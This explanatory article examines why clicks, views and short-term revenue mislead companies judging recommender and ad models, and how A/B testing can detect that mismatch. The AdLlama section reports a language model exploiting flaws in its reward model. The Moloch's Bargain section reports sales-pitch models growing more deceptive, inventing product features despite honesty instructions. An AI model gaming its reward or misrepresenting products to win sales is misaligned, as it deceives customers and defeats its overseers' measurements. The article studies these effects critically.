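Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of correlation. There may have been little value left to gain, or the old and new models may have given the same output in most cases. People may also find very accurate predictions unsettling, which the paper compares to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

A model can also get too good at attracting clicks. One of Booking.com's models learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. People clicked, presumably to compare them, but so many similar options made it harder to decide, and the conversion rate fell. The model was doing what Booking.com had trained it to do, so improvements in the offline click metric would not have revealed the problem.

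Booking.com's machine-learning projects still tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects, and the company learned which ones worked by testing them live.

### Which offline metrics predicted sales at OTTO

If a company can't assume that an offline metric predicts sales, it can run an experiment to find out. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, did this at the German online shop OTTO, whose recommender suggests products based on what a person has viewed during the visit. The obvious method would be to launch several models with different offline scores, but it is expensive to train and run them all. Wilm and Normann used a single model that they could adjust while it was running. In simplified form, they trained it to minimise

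w × error in predicting clicks + (1 − w) × error in predicting orders

They varied the weight w at random during training and gave it to the model as an input. Afterwards, they could set w to any value to control how strongly the recommendations favoured clicks or orders.

A two-week test in 2024 split OTTO's users at random into five equal groups, each with its own value of w. Each group received about 5.3 million impressions. All five used the same model, inputs and servers, which removed many of the differences that could have made Booking.com's comparisons harder to interpret.

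Wilm and Normann calculated two offline metrics for each setting. Recall@20 is the share of test clicks for which the clicked product was among the model's top 20 suggestions. Order density is the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order. Multiplying the two gives the share of all test clicks that the model predicted correctly and that led to an order. Sales similarly depend on CTR times conversion rate.

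| Offline metric | Live outcome | Estimated change when the metric is 1% higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | CTR | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Conversion rate | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Conversion rate | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

The product of the two metrics did predict how many units OTTO sold. The last row shows the familiar conflict between clicks and conversions, but it was mild. Dividing 0.20 by 0.90 suggests that the conversion rate fell by about 0.22% for each 1% increase in CTR, and it would have to fall by more than 1% to reduce sales per impression. Favouring clicks therefore sold more products at OTTO, even though each click was slightly less likely to lead to an order.

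The evidence is weaker than the narrow intervals make it look, because the 26.5 million impressions covered only five settings, so each offline metric had only five values. All five settings used the same model with different weights on clicks. The experiment shows that the product metric works for choosing that weight, but the metric might not predict the sales of a model with a different design. Wilm and Normann also counted units sold rather than revenue, so a setting that sold more cheap products and fewer expensive ones could have looked better than it was.

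The method needs two conflicting training objectives, and many companies train their models on only one. For these companies, Wilm and Normann propose adding an artificial second objective that pushes the model towards giving every product the same probability. Increasing its weight makes the recommendations gradually worse, and the company can check whether sales fall along with the offline score. The company loses some sales in the groups that get the worse recommendations.

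## How the link between clicks and revenue weakens after launch

A live test usually lasts a few weeks, and it measures how a model performs given the way people behave during those weeks. Afterwards, people react to the model. Advertisers lower their bids for clicks that don't lead to sales, as in the earlier two-ad example. Creators learn to make whatever the model favours, and users learn which ads aren't worth clicking, though these reactions can take months or years. The company's goals may also change.

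### Clickbait and YouTube's switch to watch time

Suppose a video site recommends videos by how often people click on them. An ordinary video gets 5 clicks per 100 impressions, and people watch it for 4 minutes on average. A video with a misleading thumbnail gets 10 clicks per 100 impressions, but people leave after 30 seconds.

If misleading videos get 10% of all impressions, 100 impressions bring 5.5 clicks and 18.5 minutes of viewing. Then creators notice which thumbnails do well and copy them. Once misleading videos get half of all impressions, 100 impressions bring 7.5 clicks and 12.5 minutes of viewing. Clicks have risen by 36% and viewing has fallen by 32%, although nobody has changed the model. The engineers could not have seen this coming in data from before the launch, because few creators made misleading thumbnails until the site rewarded them.

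YouTube described this problem in a 2012 blog post. It had designed its search and suggestions to increase views, which rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. On 15 March that year, it began recommending videos mainly by watch time. According to Business Insider, views plunged, but just as many people still visited the site and watch time rose. YouTube made the same change to search results in October, according to The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012).

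Reports differ on how much watch time rose. Business Insider says the average went from one minute to four within about a year, while Softpedia says it went from 3.39 minutes per video in January 2012 to 3.95 later that year. Softpedia also reports that total time on the site fell, whereas YouTube says that total viewing rose immediately. By Softpedia's averages, total viewing would have fallen only if the number of views dropped by more than 14%. YouTube published no revenue figures with the change, and said only that longer viewing created more opportunities for its partners to earn money.

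Creators soon adapted to the new metric too. Some made their videos shorter, so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them neither would help, because it was optimising for how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

Watch time is also flawed, because people can spend a long time on things they later regret watching. In 2019 Fortune reported that YouTube had newer internal metrics, which the company declined to discuss, and that executives had begun to talk about rewarding "responsibility". By 2021 the stated goal was satisfaction. Tubefilter (2021) reports that when YouTube's Cristos Goodrow was asked whether it was better for a viewer to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one, he said it depended on which the viewer would find more satisfying. He added that only responsibility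 mattered more than satisfaction.

But satisfaction is harder to observe than a click or a minute of viewing, so YouTube has to estimate it, and the estimate is another proxy. The Mozilla Foundation, a critic of the company, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

Views have become an even worse guide to revenue. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube (2026) has counted a view from the first frame, even if the video autoplays. It now calls the old measure an "engaged view" and still uses it to decide who can earn money. The change therefore raises public view counts without raising payments, as PPC Land (2026) points out. In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, Geerling describes how some creators' counted views fell sharply in August 2025, mostly on desktop computers, with no similar drop in revenue. Geerling's own revenue per thousand views almost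 doubled.

### Ad text trained to get clicks

Creators took years to work out which thumbnails attracted clicks, but a language model can learn similar lessons from millions of past ads at once. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to do this.

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text and suggests several variations. The researchers wanted it to suggest text with a higher clickthrough rate (CTR). They started with ads for which advertisers had tried several texts with the same image and the same target audience, so that a difference in CTR could only come from the text or from chance. From these they made about 7 million pairs and trained a scoring model to predict which text in each pair had done better. If the model gives two texts the scores r₁ and r₂, then

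chance that text 1 has the higher CTR = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

The scoring model chose correctly on about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors are probably due to noise in the data. Each text had at least 2,000 impressions, but 2,000 impressions at a CTR of 3% yield about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so chance must have decided many of the close pairs.

Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a small language model to maximise

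score − β × distance from the original model − α × length of the text

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. They added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much. Even so, after a certain amount of training the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The model had started to exploit errors in the scoring model. The researchers dealt with this by choosing a version from earlier in training, with the help of a second scoring model and some human judgements.

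A ten-week test of AdLlama, starting in February 2024, covered 34,849 US advertisers. Half were randomly assigned AdLlama, and the rest got a model that Meta had trained only to imitate good examples of ad text. The clickthrough rate was roughly 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.1% for the rest, a relative gain of about 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for that gain, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

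These advertisers also created 18.5% more text variations, but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations could also have raised CTR even if the average text were no better, because Meta's system favours whichever variation is performing best.

The paper doesn't report conversions, sales or Meta's revenue. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that CTR is a proxy for conversions, which they considered too rare and noisy to use. They nevertheless call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That would be true if the additional clicks were as valuable as the old ones, but the experiment doesn't rule out a 6.3% fall in conversions per click, which would leave advertisers with no more sales than before.

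The click data used to train AdLlama came only from ads that people had written. Jiang and colleagues suggest training future versions on the results of ads that the model helped to write. This would keep the model up to date, but any trick that gained clicks in one round would become more common in the training data for the next.

### Sales pitches trained on simulated customers

Training on sales instead of clicks may not solve the problem, because a misleading claim can also produce a sale. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked for this effect in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Given an Amazon description of an electronics product, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, with a different personality for each.

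El and Zou trained models in two ways. One method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches, and the other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. They then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products and had GPT-4o check the pitches for misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the original | Pitches with misrepresentation, before | After |
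|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. A "sale" here means that a customer preferred one pitch over another, and customers could not choose to buy nothing.

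In one example, the original pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After the simpler training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After the other training, it described soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description. El and Zou found such problems even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

Misrepresentation became more common in all four cases, but it can't explain most of Llama's gain. In the last row, the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.32 percentage points. Even if all of those extra pitches had won, instead of half of them, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain. The rest may have come from livelier writing or from exaggeration too mild for the check to catch. Qwen became more misleading but sold hardly any more. These results suggest that a company could remove the false claims and keep most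 of the gain.

After the same training on social media posts, both Qwen's and Llama's posts won more readers. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's posts contained less disinformation than before.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. But nobody bought anything, so nobody found out that a case wasn't silicone. The experiment therefore didn't measure the returns, complaints and lost repeat customers that a false claim would bring a real shop.

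### Users who learn to ignore ads

People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, an effect known as ad blindness. It is hard to measure because changing the ads also affects clicks immediately, and this immediate effect is usually much larger and varies with the season and with other updates to the system. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separated the two effects on its search pages.

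One method is to run an ordinary A/B test for several months and then give both groups the same ads. If the groups still click at different rates, the difference must come from what users learned during the test. The drawback is that the company has to wait until the test is over to measure this learning.

The other method gives results along the way. Google shows the new version, B, to one fixed group for the whole period. Each day it also shows B to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old version, A. Both groups see the same thing that day, and they differ only in what they have seen before. (Google actually tracks browser cookies, so it can lose sight of people who delete theirs.)

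Suppose B shows 30% more ads per search. On one day in the third month, the results might look like this:

| Ads seen today | Ads seen in previous months | CTR per ad |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3.0% |
| B | A | 2.5% |
| B | B | 2.3% |

The clickthrough rate drops immediately from 3.0% to 2.5%, perhaps because the additional ads are less relevant. It then falls another 8%, to 2.3%, as people learn to click on ads less often. At first B brings in 8% more clicks per search, because 1.3 × 2.5 ÷ 3.0 = 1.08. After three months the gain is gone, because 1.3 × 2.3 ÷ 3.0 is just under 1. If the price of a click hasn't changed, Google now shows 30% more ads for about the same revenue.

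For ten changes to Google's ads, Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly following

learned change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−λt))

where λ is the speed of learning, about the same for all ten. If half the change took 60 days, for example, only 15% of it would have happened by the end of a two-week test.

Learning can also work in the platform's favour. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), people became more willing to click after seeing good ads and less willing after seeing bad ones. The relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to made the difference. This pattern also makes it less likely that a quirk of long-lasting cookies produced the measured effect, since there is no reason for such a quirk to depend on ad quality.

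In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Halving the ads loses no revenue if the average remaining ad earns twice as much as the average ad did before. Google would presumably remove the weakest ads first, which would raise the average somewhat, but the rest of the increase would have to come from higher prices or from people clicking more. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's search ads, report that the cut was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures. Their method can't measure how advertisers react, because it randomises users, not advertisers.

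In a more recent experiment on Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 users to install a browser extension. For some users it hid 82% of the ads, yet they spent only 6% more time on Facebook, which suggests that people mind the number of ads less than one might expect. For others it replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones, which sharply reduced ad clicks and also reduced long-run engagement. Google's results don't conflict with this, since someone can stay on a site just as long while paying less attention to its ads. Both studies also suggest that well-chosen ads matter a great deal. The possible drop in unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops after ChatGPT introduced ads may be a similar reaction.

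### The Bing bug that raised revenue

Like clicks, revenue measured over a few weeks can be a misleading proxy for revenue over several years. Short-term revenue can rise because a product has become worse.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant by comparison. Bing's top executives had set goals for its share of all searches and for revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by the company's main measures.

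Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers. To find a better guide, they break down the number of queries:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users doesn't help judge an experiment, because the design fixes the size of each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a lower number could mean that people found the answer sooner or gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied and come back more often.

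Suppose an average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. Worse search results might raise queries per session to 2.2 and the total to 22. If users then go elsewhere more often and have only 8 sessions, the total falls to 17.6. Revenue takes longer to fall below its old level. With revenue per session up by 30%, Bing would still earn more per user until sessions fell by about 23%. A company that watched only revenue could lose almost a quarter of its sessions before noticing anything wrong.

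The paper gives no figure for sessions per user during the bug, so the case shows why queries and revenue are bad guides, but not that sessions would have revealed the problem. People may also take months to change their habits, so sessions could stay flat throughout a short test. Still, worse results give people no obvious reason to start more sessions.

In a later experiment, Bing added extra links to its ads (Bing, 2013). Revenue rose but engagement fell, probably because the ads took up more of the page. Bing then reduced the average number of ads per search until the effect on users was neutral, and the change still increased annual revenue by tens of millions of dollars.

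### When the company changes its goal

Sometimes a proxy fails because the company's goal changes. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers about running machine-learning models in live products. One engineer, who worked on recommender systems at a large company, was running an experiment that produced "a huge gain on the product metrics". Partway through, the company changed its priority metrics, and the engineer had to abandon the experiment even though the original metric was still improving. The engineer said the priority could be revenue, installs or clicks, depending on the company's plans at the time.

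Suppose a new model raises installs by 10% and lowers revenue by 2%. A company trying to grow would launch it, but if the company's goal changes to profit halfway through the test, it will reject the model even though the predictions are as good as before. Similarly, when YouTube made its switch in 2012, the results of a team that had spent the previous year finding ways to increase views would have lost most of their value in a day.

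One anonymous engineer's account, without figures, doesn't show how often such things happen. But slow testing gives companies plenty of time to change their minds. Another engineer in the study, who managed an ads team, said that trying out a new idea took more than three months. About 40% to 50% of ideas reached an initial launch, and the team later dropped around half of those for legal, privacy or other reasons. That engineer also found it hard to tell whether a launch had worked, because users' habits kept changing gradually for unrelated reasons.

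## Detecting the mismatch in live experiments

An A/B test should reveal when a new model raises clickthrough rate (CTR) while sales stay flat or fall, because unrelated changes in users' habits affect both groups alike. But sales are much rarer than clicks, so a test that measures CTR precisely may be unable to tell flat sales from a serious drop.

### How many impressions a test needs

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a widely used rule of thumb for the number of observations in each group:

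n = 16 × variance ÷ effect²

The effect is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The 16 comes from the customary choices of a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Suppose CTR is 2% and the company wants to detect a relative change of 2%, which means a rise to 2.04% or a fall to 1.96%. The variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and the effect is 0.0004, so

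n = 16 × 0.0196 ÷ 0.0004² ≈ 2 million impressions

Now suppose 1% of clicks lead to a $50 purchase. One impression in 5,000 produces a sale, and the average impression is worth one cent. The variance is about 0.0002 × 50² = 0.5, and 2% of a cent is $0.0002, so

n = 16 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0002² = 200 million impressions

Each group needs about 40,000 events, whether the test counts clicks or purchases. Purchases are a hundred times rarer, so a purchase test has to be a hundred times larger.

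A test with 2 million impressions per group can therefore detect the change in CTR but gives almost no information about value. If it found no difference in value per impression, the 95% interval would still run from about −14% to +14%. A real 2% fall in value would be statistically significant only about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-positive rate.

Real tests need even larger samples, because the formula assumes independent observations and someone who clicked on one ad is more likely to click on another. If each user sees 20 impressions and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of 0.05, both sample sizes nearly double, because 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Variation in purchase values increases only the second sample size, which rises from 200 million to 400 million if the standard deviation of purchase values equals their average.

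### Tracing the lost value

Suppose a large enough test finds that CTR rose by 5% while value per impression fell by 2.3%. It makes sense to check the records before looking for an explanation in people's behaviour, since faulty records would undermine every later step of the analysis. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* warns that ignoring data-quality problems can lead to conclusions that hurt the product. One quick check is to count the users in each group. In a test that should split users equally, chance would produce a gap as large as 1,000,000 versus 995,000 only about once in 2,500 tests. The new version may be crashing on some phones, in which case the missing users are not a random sample.

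The next check is calibration. If a new model overestimates purchase probabilities by 20%, an automated bidding system that relies on them will bid 20% too much. The platform's revenue may rise during the test only because advertisers are overpaying. Engineers can detect the overestimate by dividing the average prediction by the observed purchase rate, separately for high and low predictions.

If the records are sound, the engineers can break the result into its parts:

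value per impression = CTR × conversion rate × value per conversion

In this case the changes might be 1.05 × 0.94 × 0.99 = 0.977, so most of the loss comes from the 6% fall in conversion rate. A larger fall in value per conversion would have suggested that the model was favouring cheap products.

The conversion rate can fall without anyone becoming less likely to buy. If 100 clicks used to produce 5 sales and 105 clicks now produce the same 5 sales, the rate falls from 5% to 4.8%, but the shop has lost no sales. The test assigned people at random, not clicks, so the people who clicked in one group may differ from those who clicked in the other. Sales per user are a safer basis for the decision, and they also account for any change in the number of impressions each person sees.

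Engineers can then compare new users with regular ones, or campaigns that pay per click with campaigns that pay per conversion. A loss confined to one kind of campaign is easier to explain and perhaps to fix. But with 20 comparisons at the 5% level, on average one will look significant by chance, so a surprising result should be checked in a new experiment.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, explain that when an advertiser compares two ads on Meta, the delivery system may show them to different kinds of people. The ad with the higher CTR may then have been shown to people who click more.

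Ads can also shift sales without adding to them. A sponsored listing may take a sale from the unpaid listing below it, or bring forward a purchase the customer would have made next week. If sales through ads rise by $10,000 and the shop's total sales rise by only $1,000, the other $9,000 came from elsewhere in the shop. The grocery-delivery company Instacart checks for this by comparing randomly chosen users who see an advertiser's ads with others who don't. It repeats the comparison for different versions of its ad system to tell whether a new version produces more incremental sales.

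### Keeping some users on the old system

Some losses take months to appear, so companies sometimes keep a small random group on the old system after a launch. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. In one, Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The signals for clickbait and "adsfarm" content mattered most. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A one-month test would have favoured removing the signals.

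YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the group that still had the old ranking.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most workshop participants didn't consider them a widespread problem, and Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, 95% of which would have led to the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months. But two months is too short to rule out the Facebook pattern, and companies rarely run longer tests. The participants thought reversals were more likely with changes to content quality, some pricing experiments, and games that push players hard to spend money. An effect can also change in size without reversing. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could be more than twice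 as large after a year as after two months.

Keeping a group on the old system after launch also helps correct for luck in the original tests. Companies launch the changes that did best in tests, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that this selection makes the measured gains too high on average. Comparing the two groups using data collected after the launch gives a fresh estimate.

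The group kept on the old system can be fairly small. Because everyone else serves as the comparison, it needs about half the impressions given by the rule of thumb, or 100 million to detect a 2% change in value in the earlier example. If the new system earns 2% more, keeping 1% of users on the old one costs 0.02% of revenue.

But this method can miss advertisers' reactions. When advertisers lower their bids because clicks have become less valuable, they usually lower them for all users, including those on the old system. Revenue then falls in both groups, and the difference between them understates the damage. Google's method for measuring how users learn to ignore ads has the same limitation.

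### Guardrails and launch rules

A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse for a change to launch. Because every measurement is noisy, a company has to decide what counts as "worse". If it blocks only changes with a statistically significant fall in revenue, it will block almost no changes when its tests are small. The test with 2 million impressions per group would miss a 2% loss of value 94% of the time.

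*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) analyses a stricter rule, under which the company launches a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail is significantly "non-inferior". A guardrail is non-inferior if the test rules out a loss larger than the maximum the company has chosen to accept.

Say the company will accept a loss of up to 1% in value per impression, and CTR has risen significantly, by 2%.

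| Change in value per impression | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5% | +0.3% to +2.7% | Launch |
| 0% | −0.8% to +0.8% | Launch only if CTR counts as a success metric |
| 0% | −6% to +6% | Collect more data |
| −3% | −4.5% to −1.5% | Don't launch |

The second row is the most troublesome. The guardrail has worked, but if a gain in CTR counts as a success, the company will keep launching changes that bring clicks and no additional value. Each launch might also lose a little value. Ten launches that each reduced value by 0.8% would together reduce it by almost 8%, although every one of them passed. The company can avoid this by requiring a gain in value itself, at least when the test is large enough to detect one. In the earlier example, an interval as narrow as the second row's would require about 600 million impressions per group.

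Adding guardrails makes it harder to launch good changes as well as bad ones. If a good change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it passes all five only 33% of the time. To pass all five 80% of the time, it would need about a 96% chance on each, which requires a larger test.

Some companies therefore treat a guardrail as a warning instead of an automatic veto. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender system that AI agents improve by running experiments. Severe deterioration blocks a change, moderate deterioration sends it to a human reviewer, and some metrics are only for monitoring. The possible verdicts are to keep the change, discard it or extend the test.

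Another way to settle disagreements between metrics is an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), a single score that decides whether a change has succeeded. For example, a company might use

OEC = % change in revenue + 3 × % change in sessions per user

The weight of 3 means the company would give up 3% of its current revenue to avoid losing 1% of sessions. A change that raises revenue by 2% and lowers sessions by 1% scores −1, so the company rejects it. Fixing the weights in advance prevents a team from deciding, after seeing the results, that the metric that rose was the important one. But a very large gain in revenue could still outweigh a disastrous loss of sessions, so it is sensible to use guardrails as well.

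Choosing the weights can be as hard as resolving the original disagreement. Companies can estimate them from past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) proposes judging launch rules by the total gains they would have produced in such experiments.

### Indeed's choice between model accuracy and applications

Teams at the job site Indeed had no common rule for deciding which models to launch. Some relied on measures of model accuracy and others on user behaviour. Indeed's *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?*, published in 2025, compares the two approaches. Normalized entropy is a model's log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average rate, so lower is better. The apply rate measures how often people apply for jobs. Indeed's experiments used clicks on the apply button to measure clickthrough rate and submitted applications to measure conversion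 rate, according to Wu, Pang and Cai (2024).

Indeed's models rank jobs, adjust advertisers' bids and filter out poor matches. More accurate predictions help most directly with filtering. In ranking, a formula combines several predictions, so improving one may hardly change the order. The formula can also maximise the wrong outcome. For its emails inviting people to apply, Indeed once maximised the expected number of positive responses to applications, although its goal was to get more people hired.

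And because normalized entropy is based on log loss, better calibration alone can improve it without changing the ranking at all.

Indeed recommends basing launch decisions on product metrics, such as applications or the relevance of matches, with normalized entropy as a guardrail. For models that affect bids, it also recommends monitoring the ratio of the average prediction to the observed rate. It recommends basing the decision on revenue only when the change is to the bidding system. Otherwise it would just monitor revenue, because more clicks or applications can raise revenue for a while even if users get nothing useful from them.

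Applications are a proxy too. People can, with little effort, apply for jobs that don't suit them, and they may apply for more jobs because their earlier applications were unsuccessful. Indeed therefore suggests combining measures of activity with measures of how well a job fits the person.

The post's argument is based on how Indeed's systems work. It includes no experimental results, so it doesn't show how often the two approaches would have led to different launch decisions, but its advice fits Booking.com's finding that larger offline gains didn't bring larger business gains.

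### When both groups spend the same budget

Even a precise measurement of revenue in a test can fail to predict revenue after a full launch. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020), a paper from LinkedIn, describes an imaginary advertiser with a $100 budget that buys five impressions at $20 each. In a test, three of them might go to the group with a better model and two to the group with the old one, so the new model appears to earn 50% more. But when the platform gives the new model to everyone, the advertiser still spends $100, and revenue doesn't change.

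The advertiser may get better impressions for its money and raise its budget later, but the test hasn't measured that. Advertisers who don't use up their budgets can spend more straight away, so part of a measured gain may be real.

At LinkedIn, ignoring this interference typically led to overestimates of "one to two times". A later version of the paper, *Trustworthy and Powerful Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, reports a bias of up to 230% of the true effect. With a bias that large, a real gain of 1% would look like a gain of 3.3%.

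LinkedIn's solution is to divide each campaign's budget between the groups in proportion to the number of users in each. Each half of the advertiser's $100 can then pay for impressions in only one group, so the new model can't take money from the old one. LinkedIn also considered assigning whole campaigns to one model or the other, and switching the entire marketplace back and forth between the models. Both are much less sensitive. For an effect that a budget-split test had an 80% chance of detecting, the campaign test had a 5.2% chance in one marketplace and 12% in another. The switching test had about a 5% chance in both, no better than the rate of false alarms. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) points out that campaign budgets range from under $100 to over $1 million, so a few huge campaigns can dominate the result of a campaign test.

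Splitting budgets works less well when they are small. Joy (2025), in *How DoorDash Ads keep consumers first with budget A/B experimentation*, notes that the charge for a single order can be a large part of a restaurant's daily budget. Running several tests at once makes this worse. Two tests, each with two groups, require four separate budgets, and five such tests require 32, which would leave $12.50 in each if the daily budget were $400.

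The fashion retailer Zalando splits budgets across simultaneous tests. Restelli and Garcia Alvarado (2026), in *Scaling Reliable Experimentation in a Two-Sided AdTech Marketplace*, report that its advertising business ran 8 experiments in 2023, without budget splitting, and more than 60 in 2025, with it. They also list remaining sources of interference, such as software and staff adjusting a campaign's budget and bids based on its combined results in both groups.

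Meta tried dividing its advertising market into fairly separate submarkets and running a different budget-split test in each. Liao, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria*, compared 99 of these tests with ordinary budget-split tests of the same changes. The two designs agreed on whether a change was positive, neutral or negative in 75% of cases, and in 79% after the researchers excluded results that failed a guardrail. The best they could expect was 81.5%. At 90% confidence, each test of a change with no effect comes out neutral 90% of the time, positive 5% and negative 5%, so two perfect tests agree with probability

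0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 81.5%

Most of the disagreement was therefore no more than chance would produce.

Advertisers also affect one another by competing in auctions, which seems to have hidden a large potential loss in an Amazon experiment. *Cross-Unit Spillovers in A/B testing* (Jain, Hut and colleagues, 2023) analyses a five-week experiment in late 2022 that gave half of 111,305 advertisers budget recommendations for new campaigns. On the first of nine unnamed metrics, advertisers with the recommendations scored 47 points higher than the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. But advertisers scored lower when more of their close competitors had the recommendations. Jain and colleagues estimate that giving them to everyone in a group of competitors would lower the metric by 946 points, or 13% of the control group's average.

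That estimate comes largely from small groups of competitors, because the share with recommendations was always close to half in large groups. It also assumes that the harm grows linearly, and a more flexible model gave a smaller effect. Still, the experiment was large and the estimated harm was statistically clear, so a launch based on the 47-point difference would have been risky.

Interference can also make a good model look bad. Old and new models often learn from the same logs, so the new one trains partly on ads that the old one chose. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) warn in *BAFF* that this can lead a company to discard the better model. Training each model only on its own logs removes the bias but leaves each with less data. Oh and colleagues instead let the new model learn from the old one's impressions only where the new model would also have ranked the ad highly and bid nearly as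 much. In a live test, this kept CTR and click prices closer to those of a model trained without interference than sharing all the logs or none of them did.

*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that tests generally favour the existing system, because creators and other suppliers have adapted to it and the new model controls only a small share of traffic. For example, a new model that rewards better videos may look mediocre until creators have a reason to make them.

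## Choosing a proxy from the record of past experiments

Few live tests can measure long-term revenue, so companies judge many changes by a metric they can measure sooner. A correlation between that metric and revenue across users doesn't show that raising the metric will raise revenue. People who click more may also spend more only because they are keener shoppers, in which case a change that adds clicks may not add any spending.

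Suppose half of a shop's users are keen shoppers and half are casual browsers, and the shop tests a new recommendation model.

| Monthly average per user | Clicks, old model | Clicks, new model | Spending, old model | Spending, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen shoppers | 10 | 11 | $20 | $18 |
| Casual browsers | 2 | 4 | $2 | $2 |
| Everyone | 6 | 7.5 | $11 | $10 |

Under both models, people who click more spend more. Under the old model, each additional click goes with $2.25 more spending. Spending falls by $1 when clicks rise by 1.5, though an analyst relying on the old model's figures would expect it to rise by about $3.38.

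Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, "surrogate" being the medical term for a proxy. A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved it because patients with fewer irregular heartbeats were less likely to die of heart disease, but later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths.

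### When a proxy can stand in for revenue

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition, now known as surrogacy, that rules the paradox out. Among people with the same proxy value and the same characteristics before the test, the outcome must not depend on which version they got. For example, once an analyst knows how much someone clicked and their characteristics before the test, knowing whether they had the old or the new model must not help predict what they spend.

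Surrogacy fails if a change affects revenue other than through the proxy. The medical paper *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* mentions a treatment that improves the surrogate but also carries a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. In the shop, the new model might fill the page with tempting items and push out products that people used to buy.

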